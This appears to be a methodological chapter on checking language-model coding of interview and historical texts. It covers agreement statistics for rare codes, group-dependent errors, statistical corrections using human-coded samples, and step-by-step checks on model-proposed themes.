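For a rare code, the number of passages that have it matters more than the size of the sample. If a sample of 200 passages contains 20 workarounds and the model finds 18, it has found 90 percent of them, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 70 to 97 percent. If the model finds 90 out of 100, the interval runs from 83 to 94 percent. The home-care team draws 300 passages for improving the prompt and 1,000 for the test, and only the model codes the remaining 20,000.

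### What 90 percent agreement can hide

People assign the code for workarounds to 100 of the 1,000 test passages. The model is right about 90 percent of those passages and 90 percent of the other 900.

| | People: workaround | People: no workaround | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: workaround | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model: no workaround | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model marks workarounds in 18 percent of passages, when the true rate is 10 percent, and half of the passages it marks contain none. It makes mistakes at the same rate on passages with and without workarounds, but there are nine times as many without, so most of its errors are false positives.

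| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement (accuracy) | Share of passages on which model and people agree | (90 + 810) / 1,000 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of the model's positives that are right | 90 / 180 = 50% |
| Recall | Share of the true cases that the model finds | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.64 |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) = 0.59 |

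If the model marked 18 percent of passages at random and people marked 10 percent at random, both would mark 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8 percent of passages and both would leave 0.82 × 0.90 = 73.8 percent unmarked. Chance agreement is therefore 75.6 percent. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Raw agreement is misleading here because "no" is nearly always the right answer. A program that never marked a workaround would also agree with people 90 percent of the time, but its recall and kappa would be zero. In the next table, the model's accuracy stays the same and only how common the code is changes.

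| True rate | Reported rate | Raw agreement | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 18% | 90% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 12% | 90% | 16% | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Most codes in interview research are rare, so the lower rows show the usual case. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports the same pattern among human coders. Three PhD students coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four studies where fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive, the students agreed on more than 85 percent of texts, but Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45. Alpha resembles kappa but allows more than two coders. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. For the home-care model, alpha would be 0.58.

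Neither kappa nor alpha shows whether a model's errors are mostly misses or false positives. A second model that missed half the workarounds but had no false positives would have a kappa of 0.64, close to the first model's 0.59. Yet it would report a rate of 5 percent, compared with the first model's 18 percent. A paper should therefore print the four counts in the first table, from which readers can calculate the other figures.

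Which errors matter depends on the use. If an analyst wants the model to find passages for her to read, a precision of 50 percent wastes some of her time, but recall matters more. If she wants to publish how often a code appears, she can't use the same model's rate without correcting it.

### Finding out why the codes differ

When the model disagrees with the reference labels, the model may be wrong, but Tai and Li distinguish three other possible causes. The human label may be wrong or inconsistent. The codebook may be unclear in a way that better wording would fix. Or the codebook may leave open a substantive question that can't be settled without changing what the code measures. For each pattern of errors, they read five to ten affected documents and revise the codebook only if the same fault in its wording appears in most of those cases.

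Trained coders can agree with each other even when their codebook is weak, because they remember decisions that nobody wrote down. Tai and Li give the example of a codebook for how politicians claim credit after European summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while outside coders with only the published text reached about 0.43. A model, like the outside coders, has only the written instructions. In one of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised agreement among the three human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose, though two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

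If the codebook is clear and the model still fails, the cause may be the prompt, the particular model or the task itself. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, warn researchers against concluding from one bad prompt that language models can't do a task, and against endlessly rewording a prompt when the model is unsuitable.

### Errors that fall unevenly

When an analyst compares groups, the error in an inflated rate cancels out only if the model makes the same errors in both groups. Suppose the team adds 100 interviews translated into English, and these care workers also mention workarounds in 10 percent of passages. The model again finds 90 percent of the true cases, but because of the translated phrasing, it wrongly applies the code to 20 percent of the passages that don't mention workarounds.

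| Per 1,000 passages | English interviews | Translated interviews |
|---|---|---|
| True workarounds | 100 | 100 |
| Found by the model | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 90 | 180 |
| Reported rate | 18% | 27% |

The model has created a gap of nine percentage points between groups that don't differ, and more interviews would not correct it. With about 21,000 passages in each group, the usual formula gives the gap a margin of error of less than one point, so the false finding would look very reliable.

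*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95 percent accuracy can bias later results if its errors are related to the variables under study. For example, if two groups are the same size and all the errors are false positives in one of them, an overall accuracy of 95 percent produces a false gap of ten percentage points between the groups.

The best-known evidence from interviews comes from *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023). The study used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about parents' hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews. The researchers then gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2 written instructions and four worked examples for each of 19 codes. For comparison, they trained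 a small classifier for each code on some of the interviews the sociologists had coded, a method they call iQual.

ChatGPT, the best of the three language models, was right on 90.9 percent of its decisions, but its average F1 was only 0.414. As in the home-care example, most codes were rare and the models applied them too often. They also overused some codes more than others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in ChatGPT's. A researcher using ChatGPT's codes would have greatly underestimated how much religious aspirations mattered to these parents relative to secular ones.

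Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether the errors were related to the speaker's characteristics, such as refugee status, sex, education and income. The language models' errors were related to them for many codes, while iQual's errors were related to them for one code out of 19, about what chance would produce at the usual 5 percent level. One code on which the language models failed the test marked low educational ambitions. In the sociologists' coding, low ambitions were significantly more common among refugees than hosts, and the child's sex made no significant difference. In ChatGPT's coding, the difference between refugees and hosts disappeared, and parents seemed significantly more likely to have low ambitions for sons.

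iQual was not especially accurate either, with an average F1 of 0.542. Its advantage for comparing groups was that its errors were mostly unrelated to the speaker. It had also learned from hundreds of interviews in the same study, whereas the language models had seen four examples per code.

The models in that test are now very old, and all of them worked from machine translations. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) kept the main conclusion in the peer-reviewed version, which lists Llama 3 among its keywords. They now say that training a small classifier "may be preferable". Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but only a test on the study's own groups can show whether the remaining errors are spread evenly across them. The reference sample should therefore contain enough passages from every group the team plans to compare.

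### False conclusions in 37 coding tasks

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often codes assigned by a model lead to wrong findings. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from earlier social science research, such as classifying the ideology of party manifestos or the stance of tweets. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, running each test once with human labels and once with a model's. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if it did not match the conclusion from human labels on whether the groups differed significantly or in which direction.

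| | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses for which the human labels show no significant difference, and the next two cover those for which they show one. The overall risk weights the two groups equally. By this measure, the smallest Llama model was hardly better than random labels.

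The "hacking" in the title refers to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until a result is significant. With a language model, the researcher can do this by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. At least one combination hid the difference in 98.1 percent of the cases where it was real, and at least one reversed it in 68.3 percent. Even with only the seven best models, false differences were possible for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses. Each task had only five to seven prompts, many of them paraphrases.

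The study also reports that prompt choices account for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in risk, which means that some styles of prompt, such as detailed ones or ones with examples, are barely safer than others on average. A change of wording can still flip a particular result, and nobody can tell beforehand which way. The task affected risk more than the model did, and results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable.

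On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Baumann and colleagues used weighted F1, which averages the scores for "yes" and "no" according to how common each is, so a high score can hide poor performance on the rarer answer. The home-care model, for example, would have a weighted F1 of 0.91, although its F1 for workarounds is only 0.64.

These rates do not transfer directly to a current interview study. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the texts are short and public, such as tweets and news articles. The standard is also strict, since a result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as an error. But the team removed texts on which human coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier.

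The results from Nakamura and colleagues look much more favourable. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that all but the oldest agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In the seven studies with better human agreement, alpha averaged 0.61 among people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and those models. In the other seven, alpha among people averaged only 0.28, which is easy to match. The three coders had also deliberately not trained together, so a trained team would be harder to match.

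Better models explain part of the contrast, but the two studies also measure different things. The home-care model could agree with human coders as often as they agree with each other and still produce the false gap if its errors, unlike theirs, were concentrated in the translated interviews. Good average agreement is a reason to consider using a model, but its codes still need to be checked within each group.

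Fixing the model, the prompt and the analysis in advance makes deliberate manipulation harder. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and asks researchers to register their plan before the model they will use is released, so that nobody can tune a prompt to it. In a test of this rule, six of the seven setups that had produced manipulated results with an earlier model failed to do so with the next. Another safeguard, from *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), is to code each text with several prompts that mean the same thing and keep the majority answer. This reduces the influence of any one wording, but the majority will still be wrong if every prompt makes the model misread translated speech.

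### Correcting the results with a human-coded sample

The reference labels can also be used to correct the model's results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple estimator for an average, such as the share of passages with a code:

θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(X̃ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(Xᵢ) − *Y*ᵢ)

Here *f* is the model's code (1 for yes and 0 for no) and *Y* is the human code. The first part averages the model's codes over the *N* passages that only the model coded, which gives its reported rate. The second part averages the model's error over the *n* passages that people coded too. For the English interviews, the model's rate is 18 percent in both sets of passages and the human rate is 10 percent, so the average error is 8 points and the corrected estimate is 10 percent.

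The estimator is right on average however bad the model is, provided the human-coded sample is random and its labels are correct. A better model only makes the estimate more precise. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*) / *n* + variance of *f* / *N*)

With 1,000 human-coded passages and 20,000 others, this margin is 1.97 percentage points. Using the 1,000 human codes alone gives a margin of 1.86 points. In this example, the model's 20,000 codes make the estimate slightly less precise, because its many false alarms add more noise than its correct codes remove.

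A later version of the method gives the model less weight. In the form set out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the researcher multiplies the model's codes by a number λ in both sums. The estimate stays right on average for any fixed λ, and a good choice makes it at least as precise as the human codes alone. Here the best λ is about 0.46, and the margin falls to 1.47 points. That is as precise as having people code about 1,600 passages instead of 1,000, a useful gain but a modest one for 20,000 machine codes. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the method still depends heavily on the human-coded sample, even with unlimited machine-coded text. In practice the researcher also has to estimate λ from that sample, which is risky when it is very small. (All these margins treat passages as independent. Passages from one interview tend to resemble each other, so the true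 margins are wider.)

Comparing groups requires a separate correction for each group. The model overstates the rate by 8 points in the English interviews and 17 in the translated ones. Subtracting the average, 12.5 points, from both rates would give 5.5 and 14.5 percent and leave the false nine-point gap unchanged.

Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, which can compare many groups at once. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each code with a corrected value:

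Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (*R*ᵢ/πᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − ĝᵢ)

In this formula, ĝ is a prediction of the human code, based on the language model's code and other information about the text. *R* is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for human coding. In the simplest case, ĝ is just the model's own code. In the home-care study, π is 1/21 for each of the 21,000 passages. A passage that only the model coded keeps the model's code. If the model coded a sampled passage 1 and the person coded it 0, the passage gets 1 + 21 × (0 − 1) = −20. That value makes no sense as a code for one passage, but it offsets the 20 unsampled passages wrongly coded 1 that the sampled passage is expected to represent. The researcher then runs the regression on these values as if they were ordinary codes.

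The team must know π, the probability that a text is selected for human coding, for every text, and it must never be zero. The team may send its coders a larger share of the translated interviews, as long as it records the probabilities. It may not leave out a group or choose passages by intuition. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels with 90 percent accuracy produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. Their correction restored proper coverage.

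Corrections reduce false findings but tend to increase missed ones. Without correction, the home-care team gets a wrong answer with a tiny margin of error. A corrected result depends mainly on the human-coded sample. If people had coded only 100 passages in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups would be about 8 points using human codes alone. The team would rarely mistake a false gap for a real one, but it would usually miss a real gap of five points.

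Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off in their 37 tasks. When they mixed human and model labels without correction, they found false differences for 30 to 38 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced that rate, and a related method lowered it to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false differences in about 10 percent of cases. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of error was about 20 percent, lower on average than with any method that used a model's labels.

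That result is consistent with the theory. A weighted correction is guaranteed to be at least as precise as the human codes alone if it uses the ideal weight, but researchers never know that weight exactly. The models in the study were also weaker than current ones. The result suggests that a team should first calculate its estimate from the human-coded sample alone. If the margin of error is narrow enough to answer the question, the model's codes add little to the statistics, though they may still help the team find passages to read. If the margin is too wide, a correction is worth trying, but coding more passages by hand usually helps more.

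All these methods treat the human codes as correct. Chew and Williams instead use an expert's decisions to correct the ordinary coders' codes, then use the corrected codes to correct the model. In their experiments, when the ordinary coders' codes were informative, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using only the passages the expert had reviewed.

### Where trained readers legitimately disagree

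An expert's label is still a judgement. For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams define the true label as the one their review procedure would assign. A different procedure could assign another label without either being wrong.

Researchers who count protests have made such choices for years. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) compares several well-known datasets. One on Pakistan leaves out all non-violent protests and separates riots from violent political demonstrations. A second merges those two categories and includes non-violent protests, but leaves out elite resignations, which a third includes. The same newspapers should produce different counts under each set of rules, so a model that matched the first dataset perfectly would agree poorly with the second.

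Researchers can't decide which coding rule to use by improving the model or the statistics. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that if a codebook defines its classes incompletely, a more accurate model or a later statistical correction only brings the result closer to what that codebook would produce, so the resulting bias remains.

In the home-care study, some care workers describe staying ten minutes past the time scheduled on their tablet to finish washing a client, which was a scheduled task. One reader calls this a workaround because the care worker overrides the schedule, and another says she is simply doing the task on her list. If the 1,000 test passages contain 70 clear workarounds and 60 passages like this one, and the coders labelled half of the 60 as workarounds, then 100 passages carry that label, which gives the 10 percent in the reference labels.

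Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range in such cases. Counting none of the disputed passages gives the lower limit, 7 percent here, and counting all of them gives the upper limit, 13 percent. To find disputed passages in a large collection, they compare the answers of several models, because models disagree far more on texts that people also disagree about. Someone still has to read a random sample to check how well this method finds them. If very many passages are disputed, the range may be too wide to be useful.

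The team should also keep each coder's original answers, because the final labels don't show where the coders disagreed. In a Big Q study, those 60 passages may be the most interesting in the sample, because they show care workers and researchers drawing the line between care and rule-breaking in different places. An analyst might do better to write about that difference than to settle it by vote. That still leaves the harder problem of judging a theme that has no reference label.

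## Checking themes and interpretations

Themes are the hardest part of a model's output to check because a theme can be wrong even when every quotation under it is real. The quoted passages may be about something else, the theme may overstate what they show, or they may all come from two talkative participants. Searching for the quoted words will confirm that they are real, but it won't reveal these problems.

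### Real quotations under the wrong theme

Goldberg, Macis and colleagues (2025), in *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey…*, used ChatGPT-4o to analyse written answers about end-of-life care from 3,931 people in the United States. Each person had chosen between comfort care and life-extending care for an imaginary patient, then explained the choice. The researchers coded the first 200 answers by hand and gave the model their codebook and all the answers. The model merged, reworded and invented some quotations, so the researchers asked it for replacements and searched the data for each one.

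Some quotations in the final table still don't fit their themes. The model placed "End it so your son can get on with his own life" under "Patient dignity", though it is about the burden on the family. It also placed a remark about a patient's lost memory under "Emotional hardship for families", though the remark doesn't mention the family's feelings.

A reworded quotation can also change which theme it supports. One respondent wrote, "It is God's role to extend or end a life." The model's version was that life "should be preserved as long as possible, according to God's will". In a study of whether people would refuse a ventilator, these statements belong under different themes because only the first is compatible with refusing one. The team, however, regards their meaning as the same.

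Goldberg and colleagues found that the model's themes, such as "quality of life", mostly described what people said, while the human themes, such as "drawing on individual experiences to decide", went further towards explaining it. The contrast looks weaker in the printed lists, where two of the human themes, "Impact on caregivers" and "Rationales provided for making end-of-life decisions", are topic headings. The model had worked from a codebook, which probably kept its themes close to the codes.

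The model produced three themes that the researchers had not: decision-making challenges, ethical and religious considerations, and patient dignity. The researchers had coded these subjects but left them out of their themes because they were less common in the first 200 answers. They suggest that the subjects may come up more often in the other 3,731 answers. The model generated its themes in less than ten seconds, but the team spent several weeks preparing the data and checking the output.

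Descriptions and explanations need different checks. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts qualitative findings into four levels by how much they add to what the text says. The home-care examples below are invented.

| Level | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Care worker 3 logs a conversation as medication." | Whether the source says it |
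| Categorical | "Workarounds" covers sitting down anyway and logging talk as medication | Whether the category is coherent and covers the material |
| Interpretive | "She regards company as part of care, whatever the schedule says." | Whether the text warrants the inference, and whether it survives other readings |
| Theoretical | "The schedule makes emotional labour invisible." | Whether the theory suits the case and the analyst applies it with discipline |

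Pi and colleagues placed 231 studies by human researchers and 69 papers on automated analysis in this scheme. Most of the human studies reached the two upper levels, while the automated systems were concentrated lower down. Pi and colleagues think it plausible that models are fairly reliable at the two lower levels and less so above them, but they did not test this. An interpretive theme needs more checking than a descriptive one, whether or not models can interpret at all.

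### What expert approval can show

Experts can usually spot an incompetent analysis, but they are less likely to notice when a sensible theme has no support, because a model can make a theme sound sensible with or without evidence.

In *Using large language models for narrative analysis*, Jenner and colleagues compared their own analysis of 138 short stories with analyses by Claude 3 Opus and GPT-o1. People aged 13 to 25 had written the stories about characters trying to eat healthily while using social media. Narrative analysis sorts whole stories by narrative type, and the researchers had identified four narratives before using the models. They then reviewed each model's decisions, checked whether its justifications were coherent and rational, and judged both models' analyses systematic and credible.

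They report that Claude's four narratives mirrored their own. The final labels were:

| Researchers | Claude |
|---|---|
| Personal responsibility | Social Media for Good |
| Role models | Learning and Inspiring |
| Social comparison | Social Media for Bad |
| Control | Facing temptation |

The researchers' "Personal responsibility" stories only loosely match Claude's counterpart. In the researchers' group, characters learn to tell good content from bad and take charge of what they look at, while Claude's group is about social media helping people to eat well. At an earlier stage, the researchers had a group of stories in which characters found social media helpful and supportive. They paired it with a Claude group that began with characters realising that online "health" content was disordered.

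The match on temptation was also partly due to the prompt. The researchers had merged two of their own groups, one about resisting fast food and one about giving in to it, and then asked Claude how it would merge the same two.

The researchers found more concrete faults when they compared the output with the stories. Claude had attached some excerpts to the wrong participant numbers. GPT-o1 had proposed a narrative for "unique" stories that might include supernatural elements, although the team had removed two fantasy stories before the analysis. The researchers decided that this narrative did not adequately describe any story in the set.

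Jenner and colleagues don't treat any single reading as correct, so they had good reason not to score the models on similarity to the human analysis. But coherence is a weak test, because a model can write a coherent justification for a bad decision. The researchers compared the groupings in spreadsheets but don't report how often a model put a story in the same group as they had.

Experts who review a model's themes may supply the coherence they see in them. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) compares models' themes with those of human clinical experts. It concedes that the models' output seemed cohesive largely because the human evaluators worked to see it as a meaningful whole. Researchers who already know the stories can likewise read meaning into a label as vague as "Learning and Inspiring".

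Expert judgement is more useful when experts answer a narrow question and can see the evidence. In *The AI Co-Ethnographer* (2025), experts saw a passage with its code and judged whether the code was relevant, without knowing whether a person or the system had assigned it. They accepted 77 percent of the human codes and 66 percent of the system's. On one of the two data sets the gap was wider, at 74 against 56 percent. They scored each finding separately for support from the interviews and relevance to the research question. Experts also scored evidence separately in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), a study of software engineering research, where a single overall rating could have hidden the different problems with two themes. One scored lower on evidence because some of the codes behind it were vague. The other, about supportive organisations and leadership, ranked low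 because it was named inconsistently and not clearly separated from other themes.

### Themes that claim too much

A theme can have some support and still be too broad. The best evidence on how models broaden claims comes from summaries of scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that widen a claim: dropping the quantity, so that a finding about certain patients becomes one about patients in general; moving a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a description into a recommendation.

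Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts contained one in 65 to 80 cases, depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.3's in 76 to 93. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, though the count for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 40. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries with those that experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

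Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made matters worse, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception.

The study measured whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim. Tense also matters less in interview research, where analysts often write up themes in the present tense. A missing quantity is a bigger problem, because "Care workers log conversation as medication" could mean three workers or all of them. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such unquantified statements differently. A model may therefore write a sentence that the researchers who produced the finding would consider too broad.

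Newer systems have the same problem when they combine many documents. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search the web and write reports with citations. They define "smoothing" as drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. To measure it, they had one agent search the cited documents for evidence supporting each main claim and another search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. They then grouped the evidence by topic, and a model scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

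For every system and every set of questions, at least 22 percent of the claims scored 3 or more, which the team considers materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85 to 93 percent. These rates are approximate because a human annotator gave 3 or more to 62 percent of the claims that the automatic judge scored that high.

Three patterns recurred. Some claims joined separate findings into a conclusion that no source had tested, some left out the conditions under which a result held, and some used words such as "definitively". An analyst could find all three in a theme. For example, if one care worker mislabels her visits and another fears her manager, a model might write that care workers mislabel visits out of fear, though neither said so.

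GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2 percent. Singha Roy and colleagues then tested both models with the full documents, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, and with the documents and instructions together.

| Share of claims scoring 3 or more | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
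| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination worked much better than either change alone, probably because a model can't include a qualification that isn't in its input. This is a reason to supply whole interview transcripts rather than retrieved extracts when asking a model to draft a theme. Even with both changes, an eighth to a quarter of the claims in this test were too strong, so somebody has to check them.

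### Seven checks on one theme

The checks below go from the quickest to the slowest. Each catches something that the ones before it can miss.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write the theme as a claim that could be wrong | Topic headings and vague wording | Precise claims that are false |
| List the passages for it | Themes with no evidence, or with evidence about something else | Relevant passages that nobody retrieved |
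| Count the participants and documents | Themes drawn from a few voices | People who were never asked |
| Search for passages against it | Exceptions and overstatement | Objections in words that nobody thought to look for |
| Have someone analyse part of the material without seeing the model's reading | Framing that came from the model, and themes it overlooked | Rare themes outside that part, and assumptions the reader shares with the model |
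| Compare rival readings | Inferences that the text supports no better than an alternative | Readings that nobody proposed |
| Ask participants | Local meanings and missing background | Patterns across other people's interviews, and disagreement that participants are too polite to voice |

In this invented example, the home-care study has 24 interviews, and a model proposes the theme "Care workers preserve companionship by hiding it within scheduled tasks."

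The theme is hard to test as worded because "care workers" could mean a few or all of them, and "hiding" could mean choosing the wrong label or deceiving a manager. The analyst rewrites it as "Most of the care workers interviewed spend unscheduled time talking with clients, record it as another task, and do so to keep it from their managers." Any part of that sentence could turn out to be false. She writes it before looking at the evidence so that she can't fit the claim to what she finds.

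The model lists nine passages, all quoted accurately. The analyst reads each in context and checks which parts of the claim it supports. All nine describe a conversation recorded as another task, but only two include anything about why. She does this herself because models judge support too leniently. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which concerns policy briefs based on scientific papers, found that leading models often labelled overstated or partly supported claims as fully supported.

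Counting takes a minute if the passage numbers identify the interview. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of the AI tools that software developers want, required the models to give participant numbers with every theme they proposed. Two researchers then read the cited responses, split or merged themes, and added ones that the models had missed. In the home-care example, five of the nine passages come from care worker 3, three from care worker 11 and one from care worker 17, so "most" is already wrong. Without care worker 3, the theme would rest on four passages from two people. The analyst should also check where in the files the passages occur, since Copilot took most of its themes from the opening pages.

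A low count doesn't make a theme worthless. Braun and Clarke argue that a theme's importance need not depend on how often it occurs. In a reflexive study, researchers can build a strong theme on one unusual interview, but they then have to say so in the report.

Next, the analyst looks for passages that count against the claim. Asking a model for "exceptions to the theme" would leave the definition of an exception to the model, so she writes down what a contrary passage would contain. A care worker might record conversation openly, not stay to talk, or have a manager who knows about the conversations. She searches every interview in full for each of these and finds six passages.

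| Evidence | Passages | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation recorded as another task | 9 | 3 |
| Conversation recorded openly as extra time | 3 | 3 others |
| Care worker no longer stays to talk | 2 | 2 others |
| Manager knows about the mislabelled visits | 1 | Care worker 3 again |
| Nothing relevant | 0 | 16 others |

In ten of the sixteen interviews where the practice didn't come up, nobody asked how visits were recorded, so "3 of 24" is a count of people who mentioned it and can't be used to estimate how common it is.

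A colleague who hasn't seen the model's themes now analyses six of the interviews. If she chose them at random, she would have a 40 percent chance of missing all three interviews behind the theme: (21/24) × (20/23) × … × (16/19) = 0.40. The team therefore includes the interviews with care workers 3 and 11 and draws the other four at random, without telling her why. She produces no theme about hiding, but she notices that several care workers wonder aloud what counts as part of a visit.

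Her analysis is not necessarily right. The models in *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* all identified themes that the human researchers had left out. But comparing her separate reading with the model's shows her where to look harder, because the differences are unlikely to be random. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study in human–robot interaction, found that human and model themes agreed less on abstract, social subjects. The human theme of power dynamics was scattered across several of the model's categories. "Hiding" is also about power, so she has reason to check a model's version of it closely.

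The order of work matters for themes, as it does for reference labels. Some of the researchers in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) recommended coding by hand first and using the model only to propose themes. Others worried that a model's themes might reflect patterns from its training rather than the data.

The care workers may be mislabelling visits to conceal conversation, or they may be filing it under the nearest heading because the tablet has none for it. The analyst asks what else she would expect to find under each reading. If the care workers are concealing conversation, they should show some fear of being found out. If they are using the nearest heading, there should be managers who know about it or complaints about the tablet's categories. Care worker 11 says she would be told off, which suggests concealment, but care worker 3 says her manager knows perfectly well what she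 does, which suggests the other reading, so neither reading explains both interviews.

Finally, the team asks three of the care workers about the practice. Care worker 17 explains that the tablet starts on "medication" and that she often forgets to change it, so her passage may not describe a decision. The team could not have learned this by rereading the interviews, because the subject never came up.

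The revised theme reads: "The schedule has no place for company, and care workers deal with this in different ways. Of the eight who discussed it, three recorded conversation as another task, three recorded it openly, and two had given it up. One feared a reprimand, one had a manager who knew, and one may simply have left the tablet on its default setting." It is less dramatic than the original and rests on eight interviews instead of three. The analyst built it from passages she had already collected, so she has to search again for evidence against the new wording.

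### Modern meanings in old texts

Historians cannot ask their participants what a word meant, but they can ask other people of the time, through what those people wrote. Take the bishop of the 1740s whose complaint about a preacher's "enthusiasts" a model might read as a remark on eager followers. The historian can test this reading in four steps:

1. List the words on which the reading depends, including ordinary ones that look familiar.
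2. Collect dated uses of each word, starting with the same author, then the same kind of text within about twenty years.
3. Look for people of the time explaining or disputing the word, in dictionaries, replies and reviews.
4. Put each possible meaning into the passage and see which ones make sense of the sentences around it.

Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary defines an enthusiast first as someone who vainly imagines a private revelation. It also gives a favourable sense, a person of elevated fancy, so the dictionary alone doesn't show which sense the bishop meant. His other sermons might, and so might the preacher's reply if he denies claiming any revelation.

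Philosophical texts need the same treatment, because a technical term can look like an everyday one. When Descartes writes of the "objective reality" of an idea, he means the reality it has by representing something. If a model's explanation defines the phrase as existence outside the mind, it nearly reverses the meaning. A source from the period helps here too. The theologian Caterus questioned Descartes about this notion in 1641, and Descartes published his answer.

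With thousands of texts, software can help find the dated uses. Simons and colleagues describe one study that traced "virtual" through nearly a century of the journal *Physical Review* as the idea of virtual particles developed, and another that traced "Planck" through thirty years of physics papers. Both studies used BERT-family models to group uses by context, then relied on close reading to decide whether a shift in usage was a shift in meaning. The close reading is necessary because the groups may reflect grammar instead, as they mostly did in a similar study of the word "theory" in almost 4,000 articles.

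A general-purpose model should not supply the period evidence. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model generated entries for the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. The entries used present-day vocabulary and included none of the words that the edition marks as obsolete.

Telling a model to answer as someone from the period does not reliably prevent anachronism. For *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues wrote 866 questions about English-language settings between 1831 and 1930, taking nearly all the correct answers from texts of the time. One question is how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would have judged Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. None of the models tested was fully persuasive, though newer ones are improving. In an earlier paper, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without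 Anachronism?* (2025), the group concluded that only training a model entirely on period texts guarantees that it avoids anachronism. In the 2026 tests, models trained that way were best at recognising likely answers but wrote much worse answers than commercial models.

Underwood and colleagues also found that people can tell real historical passages from imitations when they see the two side by side, but not necessarily when they see one alone. A historian should therefore put a model's paraphrase next to a real passage on the same subject from the same decade. Words or assumptions that seemed natural in the paraphrase may then look out of place.

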